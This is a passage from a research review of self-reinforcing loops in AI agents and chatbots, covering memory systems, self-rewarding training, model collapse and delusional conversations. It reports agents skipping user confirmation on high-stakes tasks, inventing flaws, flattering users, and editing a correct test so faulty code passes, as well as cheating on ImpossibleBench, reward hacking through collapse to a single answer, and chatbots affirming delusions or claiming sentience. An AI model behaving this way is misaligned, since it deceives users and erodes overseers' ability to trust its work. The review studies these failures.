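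To choose among these four options, the program looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and gives each option a score:

$\text{score} = \hat{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the option's average reward on those tasks, with more weight on similar and recent ones. $N$ is the number of tasks the program looked up, $n$ is how many of them used this option, and $c$ is 0.5. The square root gives rarely used options a bonus so that the program keeps trying them. In the researchers' worked example, a list of mistakes was used on two of ten tasks with an average reward of 0.65, so it scores 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19. A description of useful actions was used on four tasks with an average of 0.10, so it scores 0.10 + 0.38 = 0.48. The program therefore writes the list of mistakes.

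The researchers compared this design with storing only runs, only rules, or both. Three open models practised on 50 tasks in each of ten rounds, and the environment supplied the true outcomes. The models then attempted separate test tasks with their memories frozen. The benchmarks were ALFWorld; WebShop, which simulates online shopping; and ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments. The table gives the average success rate over three repetitions, in percent.

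| Model and benchmark | No memory | Runs | Rules | Both | Runs with temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
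| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 40.6 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

The paper's title overstates these results. Rules alone gave a higher success rate than no memory in all nine rows, and memory did worse than no memory only once, when Llama used both runs and rules on ScienceWorld. But rules alone did worse than raw runs in seven rows, and adding rules to the runs also lowered the success rate in seven.

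Anti-Persistence did not always score highest. On ScienceWorld with Gemma, storing both runs and rules scored 2.2 points higher. On ALFWorld with Gemma, Reflexion, an older method in which the agent writes notes about its failed attempts, scored 98.0%, compared with 97.3% for Anti-Persistence. On WebShop with Llama, Anti-Persistence scored only one point higher than both raw runs and Reflexion.

It also adapts its guidance to each task, so what it stores is not its only difference from the other designs. A narrower comparison changed only whether the program saved its temporary guidance afterwards. Discarding the guidance gave a higher success rate in all four settings tested. With Llama, it raised the rate from 26.7% to 54.7% on ALFWorld and from 34.0% to 46.3% on WebShop. With Qwen, the gains were 3.3 and 6.7 points.

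### Is error reproduction really the cause?

These comparisons are good evidence that saved rules can lower performance, but they are little help in explaining why. An agent may do worse because it applies an old rule to the wrong task, or because the rules take up space that more useful material could fill. Both can happen without one faulty rule leading to another.

To see whether bad rules lead to more bad rules, Wang and colleagues traced rules back to their "parents", the rules that were in the prompt during the runs they were written from. They flagged a rule if the agent succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often on test tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it did not. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points.

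This is weak evidence. A rule about a difficult kind of task will look harmful simply because the agent retrieves it for difficult tasks, and its descendants will probably concern the same kind of task. The researchers give no group sizes for these rates, had not checked the totals against the original logs, and describe the result as an association. They also did not plant a faulty rule, delete it and see whether it came back, which would be a much more direct test.

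Another of their experiments suggests that stored rules can lower an agent's success rate even when they can't lead it to store more rules. They had GPT-5.5 vet rules for WebShop before saving them, which raised the success rate of a rules-only memory from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they added the vetted rules to Anti-Persistence as a fixed set, which no new rule could enter, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

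### Lessons from bad luck

A sound decision sometimes fails by chance, and an agent that writes a lesson from the failure may abandon a good method. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, isolated this step using 256 synthetic worlds and 11 models. Each world had a routine task, such as sending invoices, and two tools that differed only in reliability. A log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs showed that the better one had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%.

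A scripted previous run used one of the tools and either succeeded or hit a temporary error. The model wrote a lesson from that run using a slightly adapted version of ReasoningBank's instructions. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the previous run's result and one memory item, and named the tool it would use first in the next run. The gap in reliability was large enough that the better tool was still the better choice after one more failure.

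After a chance failure of the better tool, the models chose the worse one 11.6% of the time with the lesson from that failure in memory. With an irrelevant note instead, they did so 0.4% of the time. The rate was also 0.4% with a lesson from a success of the better tool. To allow for any effect of the failure report itself, Nakayashiki compared the change between success and failure for the two kinds of memory. After a success, the worse-tool rate was 0.1% with either the matching lesson or the irrelevant note, so the effect of the lesson was

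$(11.6 - 0.1) - (0.4 - 0.1) = 11.2 \text{ points}$

The models varied widely around the average. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. The last two columns are for lessons written with altered instructions.

| Model | Standard lesson | Irrelevant note | Lesson after judging the decision | Lesson from a single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
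| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
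| All 11 models | 11.6% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

One altered instruction asked the writer to judge whether the decision had been sound given what the agent knew at the time. The other used the same wording after successes as after failures and let the writer conclude that nothing needed to change. Both reduced the average effect, but neither helped much with Mistral Large 4. Nakayashiki tested them only on temporary errors, so they might also discourage an agent from abandoning a tool that has really broken.

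Some choices of the worse tool may have been reasonable. In half of the worlds, the log had no statement that failures were independent one-off events, so a model could reasonably suspect that a tool that had just failed was still faulty. The effect was 18.1 points in those worlds and 4.2 points in the half where the log included the statement. The lesson also had little effect without a recent failure. When the prompt instead reported a success of the better tool, models with the lesson chose the worse one only 0.2% of the time.

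Some of the lessons were sensible, but the agent misapplied them when it read them later. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should try the other in the same run. In the next session, it started with the worse tool because the better one had failed last time. Nakayashiki did not measure how many lessons followed this pattern.

Lucky successes had almost no such effect. When the worse tool had just succeeded, the models chose it 0.4% of the time after reading the resulting lesson and 0.3% after reading an irrelevant note. ReasoningBank's instruction for failures is to propose a remedy, on the assumption that something went wrong. This may explain why failures had more effect than lucky successes, but the study did not test it. The models could also see from the log that the lucky tool was unreliable. The agent that adopted the haversine formula had no such log, so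 the result may not apply to cases like that.

### Correct lessons in the wrong place

A lesson can be right about the task it came from and still do harm on other tasks. In the previous section, correct records sometimes misled an agent because a new task only looked similar. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) found that self-written notes can carry over even to tasks that look nothing like the original.

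They distinguish two ways in which this can happen. Let $\text{sc}(H)$ be the set of situations in which the original interaction justifies a behaviour, and $\text{sc}(m)$ the set that the saved memory covers. A note is too broad if it covers situations that the interaction did not justify:

$\text{sc}(m) \setminus \text{sc}(H) \neq \emptyset$

The agent can also read a properly limited memory and apply it too widely. A raw transcript covers only the interaction it records, so any harm it causes must arise when the agent reads it.

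In the first experiment, a user asked an agent to do a small coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent finished the job and wrote a note. In a fresh session with that note, it was given a simulated high-stakes task in which it should have consulted the user or run a check before acting. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped this step less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. With raw transcripts of the same chores instead of notes, the rates were 10% to 60%.

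A model judge rated 93% of the notes as broader than the user's instruction. A typical note recorded that the user did not want to confirm actions, without mentioning the chore. But a note's breadth did not reliably predict how harmful it was, so reading the notes would not be enough to find the dangerous ones. On tasks where the agent worked through a batch of reviewed decisions, transcripts did about as much damage as notes for most models. Keeping raw runs and discarding the lessons, as Anti-Persistence does, would not prevent that damage.

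Notes can also bias a model when it scores work. After users had asked for kindness following a painful event, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. After users had complained about feedback that missed their errors, Opus 4.7 found non-existent flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

In the last experiment, agents spent ten sessions updating outdated software tests to match correct code. They were then given a correct test and faulty code that they could not edit. In 82% of cases, Sonnet 5 with its notes changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 1% with raw transcripts and 3% with no memory. Across the five Claude models, most of the altered tests now expected the faulty result. Such a test would fail if the code were later fixed, so the agent's mistake was now part of the evidence that other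 programs and people rely on.

The same kind of notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by violating the specification. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest model tested, rose only from 18% to 19%. The researchers designed the high-stakes tasks to expose harm, and they placed the note in every prompt without a retrieval step. The rates therefore measure how strongly a note can influence an agent that reads it in an unsuitable situation, not how often this happens in ordinary use.

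### Do agents follow their own lessons?

*LLM Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) found that agents often ignore condensed lessons. An ignored lesson can neither help nor mislead the agent, so a loop that depends on lessons will often stop at this point. Nakayashiki's results are consistent with this. After reading a lesson from the better tool's failure, the models still chose that tool 88% of the time, and three of them always chose it.

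The agents in Liang and colleagues' experiments followed their notes far more often. One possible reason is that their notes recorded a user's wishes or an established procedure, which a model has good reason to respect, whereas Nakayashiki's readers also had a log that contradicted the advice. The memory's position in the prompt may matter less. In *The Compliance Trap* (2026), memory that conflicted with the task did the same damage when the researchers moved it from the system prompt to the bottom of each web page.

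A model's resistance to one kind of bad memory also doesn't reliably predict how it will treat another. Nakayashiki planted a note that ordered the reader to use the worse tool on every run, without giving a reason. Kimi K3 never obeyed the note in 1,024 trials, but it chose the worse tool in one case out of eight after reading a lesson it had written itself from a chance failure.

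## Does the loop also work through training data and the web?

Suppose the lamp shop fine-tunes its model on every saved reply with a self-score above 0.7. The 30-day answer is then one of the training examples, and the new model becomes more likely to give it, even in a fresh session with an empty memory. Deleting the record from the agent's memory no longer helps, and a later model trained on this one's answers can learn the same mistake.

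Training on self-scored answers often improves a model at first, though. How long the improvement lasts depends largely on whether the model's scoring errors are scattered or all push in the same direction.

### Self-rewarding training

In self-rewarding training, a model writes answers, scores them and trains on its own ranking. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced the method with Llama 2 70B. They first trained it on about 4,800 examples drawn from human conversations and rankings, then repeated this cycle twice:

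1. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt.
2. It scored each answer three times on a five-point scale, and the program averaged the scores.
3. The program paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.
4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that uses such pairs, made the first answer more probable relative to the second.

The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The model also became a slightly better judge, and its ranking of answer pairs matched people's in 81.7% of cases, up from 78.7%. But its answers more than doubled in length, and model judges tend to score longer answers higher. It also improved little in mathematics. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off eventually.

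*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) gives one reason the loop also works through training data. The same model writes both answers in a pair, so as it improves, the losing answer comes to resemble the winning one and the model learns less from comparing them. The paper proposes taking the two answers from models at different stages of training.

### Voting instead of judging

Many later methods replace the judge with a vote. The model solves each problem many times, and training rewards the solutions that reach the most common answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 32 solutions per problem. With two of three training sets, the model improved about as much as it did when training used the correct answers.

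With the third, the model's accuracy on new problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while its self-assigned reward jumped. By then it wrote near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. A model that always gives the same answer is always consistent with itself, so it earns the maximum reward. Stopping training at the peak avoids the collapse, but finding the peak requires a small set of problems with known answers.

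Other teams saw similar failures. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only one model, a small one specialised in mathematics, stayed stable under prolonged training with votes. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models whose mathematics performance collapsed after training with votes still did about as well as before on programming tests. This may be because they had learned to insert a consistent wrong answer at the end while their reasoning stayed largely intact.

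*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that, for a single question, rewarding the majority answer drives the model's most probable answer towards certainty, right or wrong. If the lamp agent says 30 days in 60% of its attempts and 7 days in the rest, training should push the 60% towards 100%. But Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that voting corrected wrong majorities on new problems about three times as often as chance would.

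Their explanation is that all questions share the same weights. Each training step adds up adjustments from many questions, and a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in its answers. A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if it pushes the weights in the same direction as other wrong votes. If $B$ adjustments have a typical size $s$ and an average alignment $\rho$, their combined size is

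$s\sqrt{B\,(1+(B-1)\rho)}$

An alignment of 0 means the directions are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. For Qwen3-4B before training, adjustments made with the correct answers had an alignment of about 0.022 on problems where the majority was right. The errors from wrong votes had an alignment of 0.0004 or less. At these values, 400 correct adjustments add up to about 63 times the size of one adjustment, but 400 errors add up to only about 22 times the size of one error.

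Wilson and colleagues also flipped up to 30% of the correct labels at random, which left the direction of the update intact. Flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length ruined that direction. The lamp mistake is like the rule-based errors, because a belief that return periods run to 30 days would affect many questions in the same way. Training on the correct answers still gave better final results than training with random errors.

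Confident mistakes are a particular problem because the vote rewards nearly every attempt that repeats them. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found in controlled arithmetic tests that rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Pooling answers from several models trained side by side gave results 6.2% better than the best single-model method and 3.6% worse than training with correct answers.

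### More convincing wrong answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems, rewarding answers that the model itself accepted without seeing the correct ones. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was low because the answer format left little room for reasoning.

The judge from before the training also accepted more of the new wrong answers (89% compared with 65%), so the answers themselves had become more convincing. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's scores did not inflate.

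A judge can overstate accuracy only by passing wrong answers, so the gap between its pass rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason step by step, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap was only about 9 points. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a different problem, in which a model improves on the measure it trains for but loses abilities that the measure doesn't cover.

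When the judge had to commit to its own solution before using the proposed answer, its acceptance of wrong answers fell from 72% to 1%. The rate stayed at zero when this procedure was used as the training reward. The procedure depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, which it usually could here. It would not have helped the lamp agent, which would have committed to 30 days and approved the same mistake.

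### Drift towards the prior

Over many generations, a model's existing leanings can matter more than the original data. Researchers who study the evolution of language call this kind of chain iterated learning, because each learner learns from what the previous one produced. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, its degree of belief in each hypothesis $h$ before it sees any data $d$, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

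$p(h\mid d)\propto p(d\mid h)\,p(h)$

If each learner samples a hypothesis according to this updated probability and writes data for the next learner, the chain converges to the prior, as *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) explains.

Suppose the lamp shop trains a series of models, each on one record written by the model before it. The first model reads a record of the real policy, 7 days. Every record has a 10% chance of stating the wrong one of two policies, and each new model starts out 80% confident in 30 days and 20% confident in 7. After reading a record that says 7 days, its probability for 30 days is

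$\frac{0.1\times 0.8}{0.1\times 0.8+0.9\times 0.2}=0.31$

After reading one that says 30 days, the probability is 0.97. The first model therefore settles on 30 days with probability 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.37. The probability rises to 0.57 for the second model, 0.68 for the third and 0.80 by the tenth, which is back at the prior. More records per model would slow the drift, but it would still end at the prior.

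Removing every record that contradicts the policy database would keep the probability at 0.31 in every generation. Removing records at random would not help, because the remaining records would be just as likely to be wrong.

Ren, Guo and colleagues applied this theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in LLM Evolution* (2024). In their version, each learner passes on data from its most probable hypothesis, and the chain settles on the hypothesis with the highest prior probability among those that a filter allows. They found that updating the weights amplified a model's biases more than learning from the prompt did. Language models are only roughly Bayesian, so the theory predicts the direction of drift better than its speed.

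Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested the effect of filtering over ten generations with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each generation, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages. The researchers kept all of them, a random 70%, or the 70% that a larger model scored highest, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the passages they kept. The larger model scored how well a reader could answer questions from a passage or summarise it, and whether the passage was consistent.

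The main measure was compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. Without a filter, LLaMA-2's score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. It ended at 0.33 with the random filter and 0.48 with the quality filter. Irregular verb forms also declined less with the quality filter, by 15% instead of 43%.

A model can evidently filter another model's text well enough to preserve its structure, and a check with a scorer from a different model family supported this. But Guo and colleagues measured language, not factual accuracy, so a well-written page about a 30-day return policy might have passed their filter even if the policy was wrong.

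### When the model changes its own audience

A deployed model also influences who keeps using it, and therefore which prompts its developer can collect. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied a loop that is self-consuming, because the model trains on its own outputs, and performative, because the model's performance affects the next round of data. If the model serves one group badly, people in that group leave and supply fewer prompts.

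In their main experiment, the researchers trained models to continue US news articles, starting with 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning ones. Each model generated the training text for the next. In every generation, they reduced the left-leaning share of prompts to simulate left-leaning readers leaving. A classifier then labelled the model's continuations of a balanced set of 1,000 articles, so a neutral result would be 50% right-leaning.

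The researchers compared incremental fine-tuning, which continues from the latest model, with full retraining, which starts from the base model. For comparison, they also replaced the model's text with human text while changing the mix of articles in the same way. The table shows the percentage of right-leaning continuations for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Generation | Incremental, model's text | Incremental, human text | Retraining, model's text | Retraining, human text |
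|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.9 | 55.9 | 55.9 | 55.9 |
| 1 | 63.3 | 57.3 | 62.2 | 56.4 |
| 2 | 68.1 | 59.8 | 64.8 | 57.0 |
| 3 | 71.4 | 59.8 | 64.9 | 60.9 |

Some of the increase came from the changing mix of articles, since the bias also grew when the model was trained on human text. By the third generation, using the model's own text had added about 12 points under incremental fine-tuning and 4 under full retraining. The difference makes sense because both methods carry the bias forward in the data, but incremental fine-tuning also carries it forward in the weights.

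In a second task, a preference for non-creative over creative qualities also grew. In a third, the accuracy gap between easy and hard mathematics problems shrank, but the models got worse at mathematics overall.

Keeping the data from all earlier generations slowed the growth of the news bias but did not reverse it. Wang and colleagues also tried reward-based rejection sampling, in which the model writes four responses per prompt and a scoring rule selects which enter the training set. Their version took more samples from the shrinking group. With the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, it limited bias the most of five methods on news and the second most on the creative task, after keeping the old data. For news, the rule rewarded fluency and similarity to the article's real continuation, which is outside evidence that a deployed system may not have.

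These results come from simulated user behaviour. The researchers set the rate at which one group left, so the experiment shows how a model responds to such a shift but not whether real users would leave at that rate.

### Retrieving its own pages from the web

A model can also reread its own answers without retraining if someone publishes them and a search tool finds the page. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this in *RAG Collapse* with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Both authors work at Graphite, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells advice on visibility in AI search.

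The researchers collected 1,019 questions, such as who the best Twitch streamers are, along with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited in reply. A model answered each question ten times from those pages. It then expanded one or more of its answers into articles, which the simulation added to the sources for the next round. In some simulations, these articles replaced existing pages. In the most realistic version, they joined a pool of pages, and the model saw only those that a search retrieved.

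Graphite's *AI Search Collapse* counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same things or, for questions not answered with a list, when every sampled pair of answers said essentially the same thing. Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. About 8% had already collapsed in the first round, before the model read any of its own articles. In the version with a search step, 74% to 83% collapsed, depending on the questions and model. Without self-written articles, the researchers saw only ordinary random variation.

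When the program replaced a single page, the share of collapsed questions about named things rose from 3% to 23%, close to the 29% reached when it replaced every page. After five rounds of the Twitch example, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. Repeated runs ended with different lists, so chance differences in the early answers had become fixed.

The models cited 39% of their own articles, compared with 9% of other AI-written pages and 7% of human ones. Among pages with the highest scores for directness, organisation and relevance, the rates were still 38% for their own articles and 13% for the original pages. This could be self-preference, but each article was also written to answer that exact question the way the model would. Druck and Smith did not test whether a model would cite another model's article as often.

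The collapse they report is a loss of variety, not necessarily of accuracy. They left out questions with one correct answer, for which ten identical replies would be a good result.

Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* points out that the 79.6% is also not an estimate of how often collapse happens on the real web. The simulations supplied the model's articles in every case and added no new human pages to compete with them. A detector classed 43% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for these questions in June 2026 as AI-written, but it could not identify which ones came from ChatGPT's own answers. It would also miss an article that a person wrote from a chatbot's list of recommendations, even though that article could feed the same list back to the model.

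## How often do conversations become self-reinforcing?

Conversations seem to become self-reinforcing only rarely in ordinary use. The largest study of everyday chatbot conversations suggests that roughly one in 200 to 400 escalates towards a distorted picture of reality. Rates are much higher in experiments where models talk only to each other, in some cases 70% or more. An average of these rates would be meaningless because the researchers counted different events in different kinds of conversation.

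### What the researchers counted

Some researchers counted repetition, where nearly the same text appears turn after turn. Others counted role confusion, where an agent starts doing its partner's job, or growing false belief, where a person and a chatbot keep elaborating a baseless claim. Any of these can happen without a self-reinforcing loop. A user who asks the same question five times will get five similar answers, and someone who believes a conspiracy theory may bring it up in every message whatever the chatbot replies. In a loop, earlier outputs make later ones of the same kind more likely, which most of these studies did not test.

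Chat logs also rarely contain a scoring step, so the rates below measure only feedback through the context, not how often a deployed agent completes the full loop of writing, scoring, storing and rereading.

The measured rate also depends on whether one counts conversations or messages. Suppose one person has a single conversation of 5,000 messages and 99 others each have a conversation of ten messages. A problem confined to the long conversation affects 1% of conversations but 83% of messages.

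### Ordinary use

For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. In 63% of them the user wrote only one message, so at most 37% could contain a loop in which earlier replies influence later ones.

Potts and Sudhof describe one type of failure, the "death spiral", as infrequent. In a death spiral, the user keeps asking or correcting and the chatbot keeps giving much the same answer, so the term covers only loops that the user resists. A conversation in which the user accepts a wrong answer and builds on it counts as a "confidence trap". This is one of the three most common failures, but the category also includes many isolated errors. Users gave no sign of a problem in 79% of failed conversations, so an operator who waits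 for complaints would miss most of them.

Potts and Sudhof also reran 2,000 of the single-message prompts with newer models. Seven of the original conversations (0.4%) were labeled as containing repetition, compared with none of those with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each conversation had only one reply, so this repetition can't be a loop across turns.

The best evidence on growing false beliefs comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. It used language models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One of its measures, "reality distortion potential", is the risk that a conversation will leave the user with false beliefs. Severe cases, in which the chatbot confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In 0.048%,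 there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. Sharma and colleagues regard that second figure as a lower bound, because people may never tell the chatbot what they came to believe.

Neither figure measures how many conversations became self-reinforcing. The closest evidence comes from 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential, which the researchers grouped into 132 clusters. In more than half of these conversations, the distortion grew as users sought confirmation, received it and built on it. If the 7,200 were all such cases in the sample, they made up 0.48% of it, and the distortion grew in between 0.24% and 0.48% of all sampled conversations, or roughly one in 400 to one in 200.

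That estimate is rough. The researchers judged escalation from summaries of the clusters, and a chatbot that only fails to challenge a misperception can count as a moderate case. The rating model's grades were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can mean confusing moderate with severe. The model also rated each conversation separately, so it could miss a belief that grew across several weeks of chats.

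Users who asked a model to give moral verdicts or make decisions for them mostly relied on it to the same degree throughout a conversation. The Decoder reports that the rate of severe potential was 1 in 2,100 for moral verdicts and 1 in 6,000 for decisions.

The rate varies widely by topic. About 40% of the conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind. The figure was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and about 5% for health. Operators of companionship apps should therefore expect a higher rate than the overall average, and operators of coding assistants a lower one.

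Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. This assumes that the service's model is similar to Claude and has similar users.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training a model on such ratings could therefore reinforce the behaviour, with the user as the scorer. Conversations with this potential became more common in the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025, but a change in who gave ratings could explain the increase.

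### Chat logs from people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens in conversations that show evidence of delusions. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 people through a survey, journalists and a support group for people harmed by chatbots. They left out logs without such evidence, so the sample can't show how common these conversations are. Where the model was known, most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

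The researchers used a language model to label each message. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. These rates give the most weight to the heaviest users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages. The model's labels matched the majority of three human raters only 77.9% of the time in a test sample, so small differences between the rates mean little.

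After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as they did after other messages at a similar point. Longer conversations give a loop more time to develop, but people who are already attached to a chatbot may simply talk to it for longer.

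### Whose influence lasts longest?

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to separate the user's influence from the chatbot's. They used largely the same logs, with 390,447 messages from 19 people, and labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. They then estimated how much the user and the chatbot each influenced the other's messages and their own later ones.

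In their statistical model, every delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades with each turn. If $p$ is the probability that the chatbot's next message endorses a delusion, the equation is, slightly simplified,

$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{user}}\,z_{\text{user}} + \beta_{\text{bot}}\,z_{\text{bot}}$

$z = \sum_i e^{-\lambda d_i}$

The left side is the log-odds of $p$, and $\alpha$ is its baseline. Each $z$ adds up one speaker's past delusional messages, where $d_i$ is the number of turns the chatbot has taken since message $i$. The strength of the influence is $\beta$, and $\lambda$, which also differs between paths, sets how fast it fades. A matching equation covers the user's messages.

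The table shows the estimates. The half-life is the number of turns the influenced speaker takes before a message loses half its effect. The last column gives the average amount that all past messages along a path added to the log-odds.

| Path of influence | Strength ($\beta$) | Half-life in turns | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
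| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect faded quickly. After three turns, a delusional message from the user added only about 0.06 to the chatbot's log-odds, while one from the chatbot still added about 0.56. Summed over all later turns, the user's message added about 1.6 and the chatbot's about 4.0.

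The chatbots also endorsed delusions more often than the users did, in 28.6% of their messages compared with 15.3%. Multiplying these rates by the totals gives about 0.25 for the user's influence on the chatbot and 1.15 for the chatbot's influence on itself, close to the averages in the table. The chatbot's influence on itself is the largest overall because it lasts longer and the chatbot endorses delusions more often. An increase of 1.09 in the log-odds roughly triples the odds, which would raise the chatbot's probability of endorsing a delusion from a baseline of 7% to about 19%.

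To test whether the chatbots influenced the users, Mehta and colleagues removed that influence from their model, which then fitted the logs much less well. The chatbot's past messages therefore helped to predict the user's later ones beyond what the user's own history could predict. Statisticians call this Granger causality, but it does not establish cause.

A shared topic could produce the same pattern. If a user spends an evening on a theory of faster-than-light travel, the subject itself makes delusional replies likely throughout. In the statistical model, this persistence may appear as an effect of the chatbot's earlier replies, even if each reply was a response only to the user's latest question. Sorting similar questions together created the same problem for Simhi and colleagues. The labels may also exaggerate the persistence, because the labelling model was given the three preceding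 messages along with each target message, so one delusional message could make the next seem delusional.

Feedback through the context remains a plausible explanation, as it was for Drake's "neural howlround" conversations. Researchers could test this directly by changing the chatbot's replies and observing what the user does next, but Mehta and colleagues note that inducing long delusional episodes in people would be unethical.

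### Newer models in the same conversations

Researchers can safely replay old conversations to a new model. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 people who had reported harm. At each user message, the researchers gave a newer model the original conversation up to that point and asked for the next reply. A judge model scored the reply, and the researchers then discarded it and continued with the original transcript. The test therefore shows how a model responds to a delusional history it did not write, but not where the conversation would have gone next.

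The table shows how often replies contained delusional content, which includes claims of sentience as well as support for the user's delusions.

| Model | Replies with delusional content |
|---|---|
| Original chatbots in the logs | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.0% |
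| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

The original rate of 86.2% is a misleading baseline because the researchers chose excerpts in which the chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o was the chatbot in 64% of the excerpts, yet it produced delusional content only 50.3% of the time when it answered the same messages again. GPT-5.4 is still a large improvement on that figure.

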